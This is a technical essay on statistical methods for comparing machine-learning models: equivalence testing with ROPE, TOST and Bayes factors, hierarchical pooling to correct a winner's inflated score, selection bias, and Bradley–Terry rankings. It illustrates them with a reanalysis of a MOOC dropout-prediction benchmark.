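### ROPE, TOST and Bayes factors

Lakens (2017) compared Kruschke's rule with TOST and found little difference in practice. On one simulated dataset, the 95% highest density interval ran from −0.10 to 0.42 and the 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.41. With 100 people per group and a ROPE of half a standard deviation either way, Kruschke's rule had about an 88% chance of establishing equivalence. TOST had nearly the same chance with the same sample size at the matching 2.5% level. TOST has more power at its usual 5% level because it uses a narrower 90% interval.

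Lakens considers the use of prior information the main advantage of the Bayesian method, especially with few data. He also warns that the method doesn't directly control error rates when a researcher makes many comparisons. Shrinkage limits the errors, but the error rate can still rise well above 5%.

A Bayes factor for equivalence measures how much the data shift the odds that the difference lies inside the region:

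Bayes factor = (posterior odds of the ROPE) / (prior odds of the ROPE)

*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (2019) uses the link between the two approaches to compute Bayes factors from the posterior draws that standard Bayesian software produces.

The Bayes factor is much more sensitive to the prior than the posterior probability is, because it divides the posterior odds by the prior odds. For the single tree against the vote of 500 trees, a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a prior probability of equivalence of 0.38, a posterior probability of 0.90 and a Bayes factor of about 14. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.10 lowers the prior probability to 0.08 and the posterior probability only to 0.88, but raises the Bayes factor to about 86.

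In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Linde and colleagues used simulations to compare TOST, Kruschke's rule and the Bayes factor. They found that TOST and Kruschke's rule were poor at telling equivalent groups from different ones when samples were small, and they recommended the Bayes factor.

Campbell and Gustafson suspected that the Bayes factor looked better only because its threshold was more lenient. They repeated the simulations with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of true difference, sample size, margin and prior. This time they adjusted the Bayesian methods to falsely claim equivalence at the same rate, either 5% or 50%, when the true difference was exactly at the margin. The methods then found equivalence almost equally often, and the width of the prior made no visible difference. TOST found it less often when the samples or margins were small, but a more powerful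 frequentist test matched the Bayesian methods.

To get a 5% rate of false claims, the Bayes factor threshold had to be set between 4 and 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior, while Linde and colleagues had used 3 and 10. Kruschke's interval had to contain between 34% and 94% of the posterior instead of the default 95%.

Linde and colleagues replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods. They have a point, because few researchers would calibrate a Bayes factor by simulation before using it. In *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, Göppert, Meyen and Franz have since proposed a way to compare the three methods that also allows for inconclusive results.

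With the default thresholds, the comparison of the single tree with the vote is inconclusive under both TOST at the 5% level and a posterior threshold of 0.95. With a Bayes factor threshold of 10, the two are judged equivalent under both priors. The data are the same, so the disagreement comes from how strict each threshold is. Campbell and Gustafson simulated only two groups with normally distributed data, but they expect similar results elsewhere. If they are right, a researcher comparing models gains little from switching methods and should put more effort into justifying r and the threshold.

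Kruschke replies to the criticism that the ROPE is arbitrary by saying that other thresholds are no better justified. Researchers disagree about whether a p-value should be below 0.05 or 0.005, and about whether a Bayes factor of 3 is enough evidence. This is a fair reply, but a conventional threshold leaves researchers less room to adjust it after seeing the results.

### How much the prior matters

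A researcher who expects most algorithms to perform similarly could replace the flat matching prior of the correlated t-test with a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of two points. On anneal with an r of 0.01, the probability that AODE is practically better would fall from 0.954 to about 0.93, which is below the threshold for declaring it better. With an r of 0.005, the probability would still be 0.99. A verdict that only just passes the threshold under a flat prior can therefore depend on the choice of prior.

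The hierarchical model is most sensitive to the prior on the degrees of freedom. The literature offers two such priors, and Benavoli and colleagues had no reason to prefer either. They therefore assigned distributions to the prior's constants, so that the model averages over many versions of the prior. Changing the limits of those distributions had almost no effect on the results.

For the Bayesian signed-rank test, Benavoli and colleagues moved the made-up dataset that serves as the prior from a difference of zero to an infinitely large win for one algorithm, and then for the other. The probability that J48 is practically better than naive Bayes, originally 0.77, ranged from 0.73 to 0.80. They call such effects minor, but one conclusion changed, because the probability that hidden naive Bayes is practically better than grafted J48 fell from 0.955 to 0.944, below the threshold.

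Those results come from 54 datasets, so the made-up dataset has less than 1% of the total weight on average. With five datasets it has about 9%, so a researcher with that few should repeat the test with the made-up dataset at each extreme and report the range of results.

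## One set of results analysed three ways

Gardner and Brooks analysed the same dropout-prediction scores in three ways. A plain average identified one best model, a significance test identified 19 and a Bayesian comparison identified four.

### The experiment

The data came from 48 sessions, or separate runs, of 17 University of Michigan courses on Coursera. They covered 117,028 active students and about 2.5 million recorded interactions. The models predicted whether a student would show any activity in the final week.

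The 96 candidates combined 24 algorithm settings with four feature sets. The click features are counts, such as days active and visits to quiz pages. The forum features describe students' posts, including their sentiment and reading difficulty. The assignment features include average scores and how long before the deadline students submitted. The fourth set combines all three.

The researchers ran five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation on each session, using the same splits for every candidate. This gave ten AUC scores per candidate and session, or 96 × 10 × 48 = 46,080 scores in total.

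A model in this experiment is a training procedure that the researchers reran for every session, using students from that session whose outcomes they already knew. An instructor who wants to write to students before they leave would have to train on an earlier run of the course, and the scores don't measure how well that would work.

Gardner and Brooks wanted to find the family of best models, which they define as the models that would do best on an unseen dataset. These models should be practically equivalent to each other and better than every model outside the family.

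### One model, 19 models or four

Under the plain average, the best model is the one with the highest mean AUC, which was a decision tree trained on all the features, at 0.901. The next model scored 0.899. Gardner and Brooks consider the difference small enough to be noise, useless in practice, or both.

The Friedman test then showed that the 96 models were not all equally good. The Nemenyi test, applied to each pair of models, found a significant difference in 2,010 of the 4,560 pairs (44.08%). It found no significant difference between the decision tree and 18 other models.

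The Bayesian comparison used a ROPE of 0.01 in AUC and required a posterior probability above 0.95. Only three models were practically equivalent to the tree, and all of them used AdaBoost and differed only in the number of boosting rounds.

The table shows the 19 models in the Nemenyi list. The last column marks the four that are also in the Bayesian family.

| Models | Number | Average AUC | Average rank | In the Bayesian family |
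|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, all features | 1 | 0.901 | 3.4 | Yes |
| AdaBoost, all features | 3 | 0.897 to 0.899 | 4.0 to 5.2 | Yes |
| AdaBoost, clicks only | 3 | 0.887 to 0.890 | 6.7 to 8.7 | No |
| Naive Bayes, clicks only, flexible curve for each feature | 2 | 0.872 | 10.7 | No |
| Naive Bayes, clicks only, fixed curve for each feature | 2 | 0.788 | 19.3 | No |
| Logistic regression, all features | 5 | 0.752 to 0.780 | 19.5 to 24.3 | No |
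| Logistic regression, clicks only | 3 | 0.750 | 24.6 to 24.7 | No |

The decision tree is the top model under all three methods. This is weak evidence that it really is the best, because all three use the same scores, so any luck in those scores would affect all three results.

### Why the Nemenyi list is so long

Ten of the 19 models trail the tree by more than 0.11 in AUC, too large a gap to count as a tie. Gardner and Brooks explain that the significance test doesn't separate the size of a difference from its variability, so a model can stay in the list because its results vary a lot. But the Nemenyi test compares two models' average ranks with a fixed critical difference that depends only on the number of models and datasets, and doesn't measure how much the difference between the two models varies.

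The logistic regression models stay in the list because few models scored between them and the tree, so a gap of 0.12 in AUC is only about 16 places in the ranking, below the critical difference of 22.6. The test would have given the same result even if the tree had beaten logistic regression in all 48 sessions. A sign test on that pair alone, with a Bonferroni correction for all 4,560 pairs, would have found a significant difference if the tree had scored higher in at least 40 sessions.

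The published critical difference also seems to use the multiplier for 48 models instead of 96. With the correct critical difference of about 24.4, the test would have separated slightly fewer pairs, and the list of 19 might have been a little longer.

Four pairs of candidates also have identical average ranks and AUCs, which suggests that the two settings in each pair gave the same predictions. For example, changing the amount of smoothing made no difference to naive Bayes on the click features. The Nemenyi test still counts the two settings in each pair as separate models, which raises the critical difference.

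A fairer comparison would have used a significance test for equivalence. Noisy data lengthen the Nemenyi list, which contains every model that the data can't distinguish from the tree, but shorten the Bayesian family, which contains only models that are probably within 0.01 of the tree. Gardner and Brooks go too far in saying that frequentist methods can never provide evidence of equivalence, because TOST with a margin of 0.01 could have done so. Much of the contrast they report comes from using a ROPE in only one of the analyses.

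### Which Bayesian test produced the family

Gardner and Brooks describe the hierarchical model, which uses the score from every fold. Their abstract in the *Journal of Learning Analytics* also calls the method hierarchical, but two details in the paper don't fit that description.

One is the running time, which the paper reports as less than ten minutes for all 4,560 comparisons, or about 0.13 seconds per pair. Benavoli and colleagues needed about three minutes for one hierarchical comparison with 5,400 scores. If the time fell in proportion for Gardner and Brooks's 480 differences per pair, each pair would take 16 seconds and the whole job about 20 hours. The paper also says that drawing 50,000 samples takes a few seconds on a laptop. At two seconds per pair, the job would take two and a half hours unless the researchers ran many comparisons in parallel.

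The reported time fits the signed-rank test much better. Benavoli and colleagues drew 150,000 samples for that test in under a second, so 50,000 should take less than a third of a second. The number of samples also fits. The signed-rank function in bayesiantests, the library that Gardner and Brooks cite, draws 50,000 samples by default, according to its *Module signrank* page, while Corani and colleagues used 4,000 for the hierarchical model. This evidence is circumstantial, and only the original analysis code could settle the matter.

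Gardner and Brooks also print the tutorial's wrong formula for the correlation between folds. With two folds, it gives a correlation of 1, and the calculation breaks down. The correct value is 0.5, which is also what baycomp calculates. Gardner and Brooks got usable results, so either their software used a different value from the one in the paper or they ran a test that doesn't need the correlation, such as the signed-rank test.

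With the correct value, the standard error for one session is 1.05 times the standard deviation of the fold differences, compared with 0.32 times if the ten scores were independent.

If Gardner and Brooks did run the signed-rank test, two of the advantages they claim for their method, accounting for variation between folds and shrinking noisy estimates, don't apply to their results. The hierarchical model might still give the same family of four, because the AUC gaps within it are so small. Less clear-cut comparisons could change, as the probabilities for AODE and J48 did in the tutorial.

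### How firm the family of four is

The best model outside the family is AdaBoost with 50 rounds on the click features alone. It trails the tree by 0.011, just outside the ROPE, and the other two click-only AdaBoost models trail by 0.012 and 0.014. The paper reports that none of the six AdaBoost models trails by more than 0.01, but these three do in its table.

With a ROPE of 0.02, the family could well have had seven members instead of four. The next models, at 0.872, trail the best by 0.029 and would probably still be excluded. The three extra models need only click counts, while the four in the family also need forum posts and assignment records. A college might gladly accept an AUC 0.01 lower to avoid collecting and processing that additional data.

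Gardner and Brooks checked the probability threshold instead, and found that raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 changed few decisions. This is only limited reassurance, because either test they might have run gives only the probability that equivalence is the most likely outcome on the next dataset. With 48 sessions, that probability can be close to 1 even if the two models would differ by more than 0.01 on many new courses.

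The family also doesn't quite meet its own definition. Its weakest member has an AUC of 0.897 and the best model outside has 0.890, a difference of only 0.007, so the data don't support saying that every member is practically better than every model outside. This can happen in any family built around the winner, because two models can be close to each other while only one is within the ROPE of the winner.

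Gardner and Brooks had no fresh courses to show which list was right, but they could have set aside five of the 17 courses, run all three analyses on the other 12, and checked which models stayed within 0.01 of the winner on the five. Without such a check, 0.901 is a validation score, and the shorter list is more precise but not necessarily more accurate. The experiment also can't test their claim that Bayesian methods need no correction for thousands of comparisons, because nobody knows the true differences between the models.

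The 48 sessions are not 48 independent datasets either, since each course ran about three times on average. If repeated runs of a course added no information, there would be only 17 datasets, and the critical difference would rise from 24.4 to about 41 ranks. The correct value is somewhere between the two. The Bayesian probabilities are probably too extreme for the same reason.

### What the researchers learned about dropout

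Gardner and Brooks suggest that a researcher who values interpretability could pick the most interpretable model in the family, probably the decision tree. The tree also had the highest average, so choosing by average alone would have led to the same model. The Bayesian comparison would have been more useful if AdaBoost had come first, because it would have shown that the tree performed almost as well. The tree may also be hard to interpret, because it had the smallest of the four penalties on size and could have many branches.

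Their main practical finding is that the choice of features mattered more than tuning. Models that used clicks consistently beat those that used only forum posts or assignments. The other 2018 study by Gardner and Brooks reached the same conclusion with a significance test, so the finding didn't depend on the Bayesian method.

The Bayesian comparison also showed that most of the forum and assignment models were practically equivalent to each other, whatever the algorithm, mainly because none of them predicted well. The researchers suggest that the forum and assignment features held little information because few students took part in the optional activities; only about a fifth of active students posted in a forum. In sessions without assignments, the assignment models predicted the more common outcome for everyone, so they necessarily performed the same. In the sample of scores that the paper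 prints, forum models using a support vector machine had AUCs between 0.507 and 0.529, barely better than chance.

The evidence on tuning is mixed. Four of the five penalties for logistic regression on all the features gave AUCs between 0.778 and 0.780, and the number of boosting rounds changed AdaBoost's score by at most 0.003. But the choice of curve in naive Bayes changed its AUC by 0.084 on the same click features, far more than the roughly 0.009 AdaBoost gained from adding forum and assignment data.

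The winning tree is the clearest exception. None of the trees with the other three penalties is among the 19 models, so the Nemenyi test found the winner significantly better than all those trees, including the ones trained on the same features. Gardner and Brooks suggest that default settings might usually be enough if the features are good, but a researcher who had tried only a larger penalty on the tree's size would have missed the best model.

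## Ranking the whole pool with a hierarchical model

Gardner and Brooks made 4,560 comparisons without correcting for their number. They argue that the concept of a false positive doesn't apply to a Bayesian analysis, and that a hierarchical model shrinks the differences between models as far as necessary. The argument comes from *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009), and it is sound when the hierarchical model pools across the candidate models. But the test Gardner and Brooks describe pools across courses, for one pair of candidates at a time. Each of the 4,560 comparisons is calculated separately, so none accounts for the winner having had 95 rivals.

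### When partial pooling replaces a correction

Gelman and colleagues argue that true differences are almost never exactly zero, so researchers should worry less about wrongly rejecting equality and more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly overstating its size. Their second argument, which matters more for a large search, is that a hierarchical model shrinks the estimates towards each other, whereas a Bonferroni correction leaves them unchanged and widens their intervals.

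Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of τ and each estimate has a standard error of SE. The model multiplies the difference between two estimates by τ² / (τ² + SE²), but it multiplies the uncertainty about that difference only by the square root of this fraction. The ratio of the difference to its uncertainty therefore shrinks by a factor of

1 / √(1 + SE²/τ²)

This factor is 0.45 when τ is half of SE, so few differences remain convincing, and 0.95 when τ is three times SE, so the model changes almost nothing.

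Gelman and colleagues tested this on simulated data modelled on a real study of coaching for a college entrance exam in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. Over 1,000 simulations, ordinary tests found at least one significant difference among the 28 pairs of schools 47% of the time. The hierarchical model did so 5% of the time, although the number of comparisons was not an input to the model. The significant differences had the right sign 63% of the time with the ordinary tests and 89% of the time with the hierarchical model.

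When real differences are large, the hierarchical model can support more confident claims than a classical correction. It did so in a comparison of US states' average maths scores, where the classical procedure controlled the false discovery rate.

The "usually" in the paper's title allows for exceptions. Gelman and colleagues discuss a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which had a p-value of 0.015. They count 20 comparisons that the study's author could have made from the same survey, and accept that a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 would be reasonable there because real differences in sex ratio are tiny. With only one reported comparison, a hierarchical model has no pool from which to estimate how large true differences tend to be. They also acknowledge that building the comparisons into the model puts "more of a burden on the model".

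### What the ROPE does on its own

Benavoli and colleagues knew that Gelman and colleagues had proposed pooling over classifiers as the remedy, but they left it for future research. Their tutorial uses the ROPE instead, because the ROPE lowers the rate of false alarms as the data grow. The protection this gives depends on how precise the comparisons are.

Suppose that 1,000 candidates all have exactly the same true accuracy as a baseline. The researcher compares each one with the baseline, using a flat prior and an r of 0.01, and claims that it is better if the posterior probability of an advantage above 0.01 exceeds 0.95. With a posterior scale of s, the observed advantage has to exceed 0.01 + 1.645s. The observed differences also vary around zero with a standard deviation of s, so

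expected false claims = 1,000 × [1 − Φ(1.645 + 0.01/s)]

The table gives the result for three scales. The last column instead assumes that every candidate is truly 0.005 better than the baseline, which is still inside the ROPE.

| Posterior scale, s | False claims if all equal the baseline | False claims if all are better by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 29 |

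Without a ROPE, the researcher would expect 50 false claims of superiority among equal candidates, however narrow the posterior is. The ROPE reduces that number greatly when the posterior is much narrower than the region, but only modestly when it is wider. With 2,000 validation cases and independent errors, s is 0.0126 and the researcher would expect about 7 false claims. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, s falls to 0.0057 and the expected number to 0.3. More data don't help with candidates whose true advantage is just under 0.01, since each still has almost a 5% chance of producing a false claim.

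The ROPE also does not correct the winner's inflated score. Suppose a college knows from years of use that its current model has an accuracy of 0.80. A researcher tests 1,000 candidates whose true accuracy is also 0.80, and the best one scores 0.829. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that this candidate beats the college's model by more than one percentage point is 0.98.

In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, Wainer (2022) doubts the ROPE-only defence for another reason. The defence requires a sensible ROPE for every metric, but the tutorial proposes one only for accuracy.

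### Pooling over the candidates

The model that does address the problem has two levels. Each candidate's score is its true accuracy plus noise with a known standard error, and the true accuracies of all the candidates follow a normal distribution whose centre and spread come from the data. In the variation on the running example, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.01 around 0.80, and the errors on 2,000 cases are independent. The researcher sees only the 1,000 scores and takes these steps:

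1. Average the scores. This gives the centre of the pool, 0.80.
2. Calculate the variance of the scores, which is about 0.00018.
3. Subtract the variance that noise alone would produce, 0.16 / 2,000 = 0.00008. The remaining 0.00010 is the estimate of τ², so τ is 0.01.
4. Calculate the weight w = τ² / (τ² + SE²) = 0.00010 / 0.00018, or 0.56.
5. Move each score towards the centre, so that it keeps only 56% of its distance from 0.80.

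The winner scores about 0.843. Its pooled estimate, which is also its expected true accuracy, is 0.80 + 0.56 × 0.043, or about 0.824. The posterior standard deviation is SE × √w, or 0.0067, so the 95% interval is 0.811 to 0.837. The ordinary interval around the winner's score is 0.828 to 0.859, which excludes 0.824.

When all candidates are equally accurate, their scores vary only as much as expected from noise. The estimate of τ² is therefore close to zero, and the model shrinks the winner's score from 0.829 to about 0.80.

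The pool has to be large enough to estimate τ reliably. With 1,000 candidates, the weight has a standard error of about 0.02. With ten, the standard error would be about 0.2, and an interval based on a single value of τ would be too narrow. A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on τ and averages over its plausible values, which widens the interval.

Suppose the researcher compares every candidate in this varied pool with the college's model, whose accuracy is 0.80. About 159 of the 1,000 candidates really are better by more than a percentage point. To show how pooling affects claims, the table gives the average number of candidates the researcher would claim are that much better under each of three rules.

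| Rule | Claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, probability above 0.95 | 33 | 6 |
| Pooled model, probability above 0.95 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| One-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction | 0.4 | Below 0.01 |

With the flat prior, 18% of claims are wrong, although the intended limit is 5%. The pooled model stays within that limit and yields about six times as many claims as Bonferroni, but it still identifies only two or three of the 159.

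This guarantee is weaker than control of the family-wise error rate. If a researcher makes 100 claims that each have a posterior probability of 0.96, about four will be wrong even when the model is exactly right, which is closer to a false discovery rate of 4%. A researcher who needs every claim to be correct should calculate the probability that they all hold, which is the share of posterior draws in which all of them are true.

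Pooling corrects the winner's score but may not change which candidate wins. When every candidate has the same standard error, every score shrinks toward the pool's mean by the same fraction, so the order stays the same. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 0.845 on 500 cases shrinks to 0.811, while a score of 0.835 on 2,000 cases shrinks only to 0.819 and moves ahead.

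### Whether selection matters to a Bayesian

None of these steps uses the fact that the researcher chose the winner for its score. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that this is correct. A posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the researcher picked the candidate before or after seeing the data, and "no further adjustment for selection is required". This seems odd because a flat prior gives the same interval as the ordinary method, which statisticians agree is wrong after selection. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020), Dawid attributed the problem to the flat prior rather than to the rule for updating it.

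A simulation in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) supports him. It generated 100,000 true values, most of them close to zero, with one noisy observation of each, and selected the 932 that stood out. When the prior was the distribution that generated the values, the 95% intervals contained 95.3% of the selected values. With a flat prior, they contained 95.1% of all the values but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

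Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, explains why the other candidates can drop out of the calculation. He imagines a laboratory that tests ten drugs and follows up the one with the highest average response. If the researcher's prior specifies the exact distribution of true effects, it already contains more information about drugs in general than the other nine noisy averages could add. So the right amount of shrinkage is the same whether the laboratory tested two drugs or 2,000.

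The number of drugs tested matters when the prior includes uncertainty about the pool's average effect. Senn supposes that the ten drugs belong to one chemical class whose average effect is unknown, so each drug's result is evidence about the others. In his example, the best drug has an observed effect of 3 and the others average 1. With the simple prior, the estimate for the best drug is 2 however many drugs there are. If all the variation is between classes, his formula gives 1.6 with two drugs and 1.0 with 100. If 90% of the variation is within the class, it gives 2.2 with 100 drugs. All these priors make the same prediction for a single drug, so testing only one would give a researcher no reason to prefer any of them.

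Dawid comments in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, alongside Senn (2013), that selection can make the answer "enormously" more sensitive to the prior. A large pool of candidates eases the problem, because the scores themselves show how widely the candidates vary.

Dawid's argument also depends on what the researcher selected. Senn describes taking 200 measurements of one drug, splitting them into ten samples of 20 and reporting the highest average. All ten samples share one true effect, so leaving out the other nine discards information about it. A researcher does the same in a model search by rerunning the cross-validation with new random folds until a favourite candidate scores well. Pooling over candidates can't correct for this unless the data include the discarded runs.

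Yekutieli uses students' exam scores to show how much the distinction can matter. The population average is zero, and ability is predicted only for students with a positive score. For a student who scores 1, the estimated ability is 0.5 if each student sits the exam once and those with negative scores drop out. The estimate is 0.10 if each student's ability stays fixed and the scores come only from that student's positive results.

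Rasines and Young conclude that researchers should generally adjust for selection even when they have a real prior, because unadjusted intervals are right on average over the prior but can be badly wrong for particular true values. In the running example, the interval from 0.811 to 0.837 contains the winner's true accuracy 95% of the time over many searches, but never when the winner is a 0.80 model that scored well by chance. Their adjustment divides the usual posterior by the probability that a candidate with a given true value would have been selected, which gives more weight to weak candidates that rarely win. This gives more protection when a weak model wins by chance, but the estimates are too low when the prior was right.

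### Where the pooled model goes wrong

A normal distribution can describe the pool poorly. Suppose 999 candidates have a true accuracy of 0.80 and one has 0.86. The better candidate adds very little to the variance of 1,000 scores, so the estimated weight averages about 0.04, and the model shrinks a score of 0.86 to about 0.803. An ordinary test would have detected the difference, since that score is more than six standard errors above the rest. A prior with heavier tails, such as a Student distribution, lets an isolated high score keep most of its lead.

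Pooling unlike candidates causes the opposite error. Suppose half of the candidates are logistic regressions with true accuracies around 0.78, and half are boosted trees around 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.005 within each family. The best boosted tree scores about 0.851. In a single pool, the gap between the families widens the spread of accuracies, so the winner's own score gets a weight of 0.84 and the estimate is 0.843. If the pool contains only boosted trees, the weight is 0.24 and the estimate is 0.827, which is right on average. The researcher should therefore give each algorithm and feature set its own average and shrink candidates towards that.

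When candidates' errors are correlated, noise adds less to the variance of their scores, because the shared part moves every score together. With a correlation of 0.8, it adds only 0.000016 instead of 0.00008. The winner then scores about 0.835 and has an expected true accuracy of 0.830. Subtracting the full 0.00008 would give a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.86 and an estimate of 0.811. Resampling the validation cases shows how much the differences between candidates vary, and this is the noise to subtract.

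No choice of weight removes the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 0.008 at this correlation and shifts the pool's average as much as it shifts any single score. The pooled model can estimate how far the winner is ahead of the others, but the researcher still needs a test set to check the winner's absolute performance.

Adaptive search breaks the assumption that errors average zero. Schröder and colleagues found that the settings Bayesian optimisation proposed late in a search scored too high on average, even before anyone picked a winner. Shrinking scores towards an average that is too high leaves part of the bias. A model that correctly described how similar settings share errors would in principle correct the bias, because the search used only the scores, but the untouched test set is safer in practice.

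### The probability of being best

A fitted hierarchical model produces thousands of posterior draws, each of which is a plausible set of true accuracies for the whole pool. The share of draws in which a candidate comes first is its probability of being the best. In the varied pool, the winner's probability of being the best is only about 0.15, because many of the other 999 candidates have some chance of being better. The winner's probability of being within 0.01 of the best is about 0.6. This second probability is more useful for choosing a model, because it measures how likely the choice is to be good enough.

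A candidate's probability of being best also depends on which other candidates are in the pool. Adding ten near-copies of the strongest setting splits its probability among the eleven, although the setting is as good as before. Candidates that make almost the same predictions should count as one.

To find the family of best models, the researcher calculates each candidate's probability of being within r of the winner. In the varied pool, the difference between two candidates has a posterior standard deviation of 0.0094, so even a candidate whose estimate equals the winner's has only a 0.71 probability of being within 0.01 of it. At a threshold of 0.95, the family contains only the winner, whereas the confidence set for the best model, built from the same scores, contains more than 600 candidates. The researcher would need roughly 10,700 validation cases before a tied candidate could join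 the family.

### Ranking from wins and losses

When the candidates have scores on many datasets, a researcher can pool over candidates by counting wins. Wainer's method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also ranks sports teams. Each algorithm has an ability, β, and the probability that algorithm i beats algorithm j on a dataset is

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The Bayesian version partially pools the algorithms by drawing all their abilities from one normal distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data. The researcher ranks the algorithms by their average ability across the posterior draws. An algorithm that failed to run on some datasets just has fewer matches.

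Wainer's main example compares five algorithms on 20 datasets. XGBoost beat a single decision tree on 17 of them and tied on the other three. Wainer gives each side half of the ties, rounded up, so the count becomes 19 wins to 2. That is a win rate of 0.90, but the model estimates 0.83. XGBoost and LightGBM, another version of boosted trees, performed almost equally, with an estimated win probability of 0.51. Wainer proposes treating two algorithms as practically equivalent if this probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, though he admits the limits are somewhat arbitrary. Even for this pair, the posterior probability of equivalence was only 0.49, so 20 datasets were too few to establish it.

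A ROPE on win probabilities works for any metric, but it doesn't account for the size of the wins. An algorithm that wins by 0.001 on every dataset has a win probability near 1. Wainer therefore lets the researcher count a difference as a tie when it is small compared with the variation between folds.

He also tested the effect of pool size by comparing the results for three algorithms alone with their results in a pool of 16. The estimated win probabilities barely changed, with an average shift of 0.006. But the probability that one algorithm is better than another became more extreme in the larger pool, whereas a correction for multiple comparisons would make it less extreme. The likely reason is that the model treats every match as independent evidence, so in a pool of 16, one lucky score on one dataset counts as up to 15 wins.

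The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea from pairs to whole rankings. It fills the places in order, and each remaining algorithm takes the next place with probability proportional to its strength. If A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the order A, B, C has probability 5/10 × 3/5, or 0.3. Each dataset contributes one ranking instead of many separate matches.

Both models give every algorithm a single rating, so they can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. In *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this limitation on seven benchmarks of optimisation algorithms with known win probabilities. The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models both made more false statements than their posterior probabilities implied. A simpler model with a separate win probability for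 each pair stayed within the corresponding bound. But that bound is an average over the statements made, so modelling each pair separately doesn't shrink the estimate for the winner of a large search.

The R package tidyposterior falls between the pairwise tests and a fully pooled model. It fits one Bayesian model to the cross-validation scores of several candidates, and by default includes an effect for each fold because some folds are harder than others. Each candidate gets a separate coefficient instead of a draw from a common distribution, so the model pools across folds but not across candidates. The package works for comparing a few finalists against a ROPE. To correct the winner's score when it was chosen from 1,000 candidates, a two-level model written in a language such as Stan is better.

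### Equivalent to a rival, but not to the rival's equal

The members of a family of best models may not all be practically equivalent to each other. For example, suppose three models have AUCs of 0.900, 0.892 and 0.884, and r is 0.01. The middle model is practically equivalent to both of the others, but they differ from each other by 0.016, which is more than r.

Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) met this problem in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, which compares 28 ways to turn a molecule into numbers for predicting its properties. They used Wainer's model on 25 datasets and widened the ROPE to win probabilities from 0.35 to 0.65 to make fewer false claims of superiority. Two models are then equivalent if their abilities differ by at most 0.62. If three models have abilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the stronger model in each neighbouring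 pair wins 62% of the time, so each pair is equivalent, but the strongest beats the weakest 73% of the time, so those two are not. The wider region also means that a model can count as equivalent to one it beats on nearly two datasets out of three.

A researcher should therefore not build a family of equivalent models by linking equivalent pairs, because a long enough chain can connect the best model to the worst. Comparing every candidate with the winner avoids this but makes the family depend on which candidate ranked first. A candidate's probability of being within r of the best doesn't depend on picking one winner, because the best candidate is identified separately in each posterior draw.

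Praski and colleagues compared each model with a traditional fingerprint called ECFP, which counts small fragments of the molecule. Nine models were practically equivalent to it, 17 were worse and only a neural network called CheMeleon was better. They then compared CheMeleon with ECFP on 11 further datasets, using the hierarchical correlated t-test, and found no definite advantage for either. CheMeleon's original lead may have come partly from selection, but the new datasets also covered different kinds of prediction, which could also explain the result.

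Their decision rule weakens the protection that the ROPE provides. A model counts as equivalent to the fingerprint if at least 95% of the posterior is inside the ROPE. Otherwise, it counts as better or worse if 95% of the posterior is on one side of 0.5, even if most of the posterior is inside the ROPE. Mol2vec, for example, counted as worse despite a 0.906 probability of being practically equivalent.

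They handled near-copies more carefully. The 28 models came from 53 variants, and the researchers first fitted the ranking to all 53 to pick the best version of each model, then refitted it to the 28 winners. Variants of one model do well and badly on the same datasets, so counting their matches as independent evidence would have made the posterior too narrow. The researchers acknowledge that picking and judging variants on the same datasets favours models with many variants. Only the conclusion about Mol2vec differed between the two fits.

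### Computing cost and racing

Pooling takes almost no computing compared with training. The five steps for 1,000 candidates use only the scores and finish in a fraction of a second. A full analysis with 4,000 posterior draws produces four million numbers. Comparing all 499,500 pairs then takes about two billion subtractions, which a laptop can do in seconds or minutes. Fitting a separate hierarchical model to every pair instead would take almost three years.

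The Bradley–Terry model is slower because it works with pairs. Wainer's examples had at most 16 algorithms (120 pairs), and each of the four simulation runs took no more than half a second on a laptop. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, 1,000 candidates would take about 35 minutes.

Training the models takes most of the computing, and racing can reduce it. In a race, the researcher scores every candidate on a few folds or datasets, drops those that are clearly behind, and uses the remaining computing on the rest. Wurth and colleagues name F-race and irace as established methods that use frequentist tests to decide which candidates to drop. Benavoli and colleagues suggest the Bayesian signed-rank test for this decision.

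Suppose the researcher splits the varied pool's 2,000 validation cases into ten folds, scores all 1,000 candidates on two folds, drops the lower half and scores the other 500 on the remaining eight. This takes 6,000 fits instead of 10,000. The best candidate has a true accuracy of about 0.832, and its score on the first 400 cases has a standard error of 0.02, so the cut drops it about 5% of the time. This mistake loses little accuracy, because the second-best candidate is typically only 0.003 behind. Keeping only a quarter of the pool after two folds would take 4,000 fits but would drop the best candidate about 20% of the time.

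Stopping when the results look convincing makes ordinary p-values invalid. A posterior probability remains valid, as Wurth and colleagues explain, but only if the model is exactly right, and then only on average over the situations that the prior describes. In their own races, the number of test problems needed to reach a decision varied severalfold between repeats on the same benchmark. A fixed design of 1,000 problems would have used more runs on average and still left some pairs undecided in nearly half of the cases.

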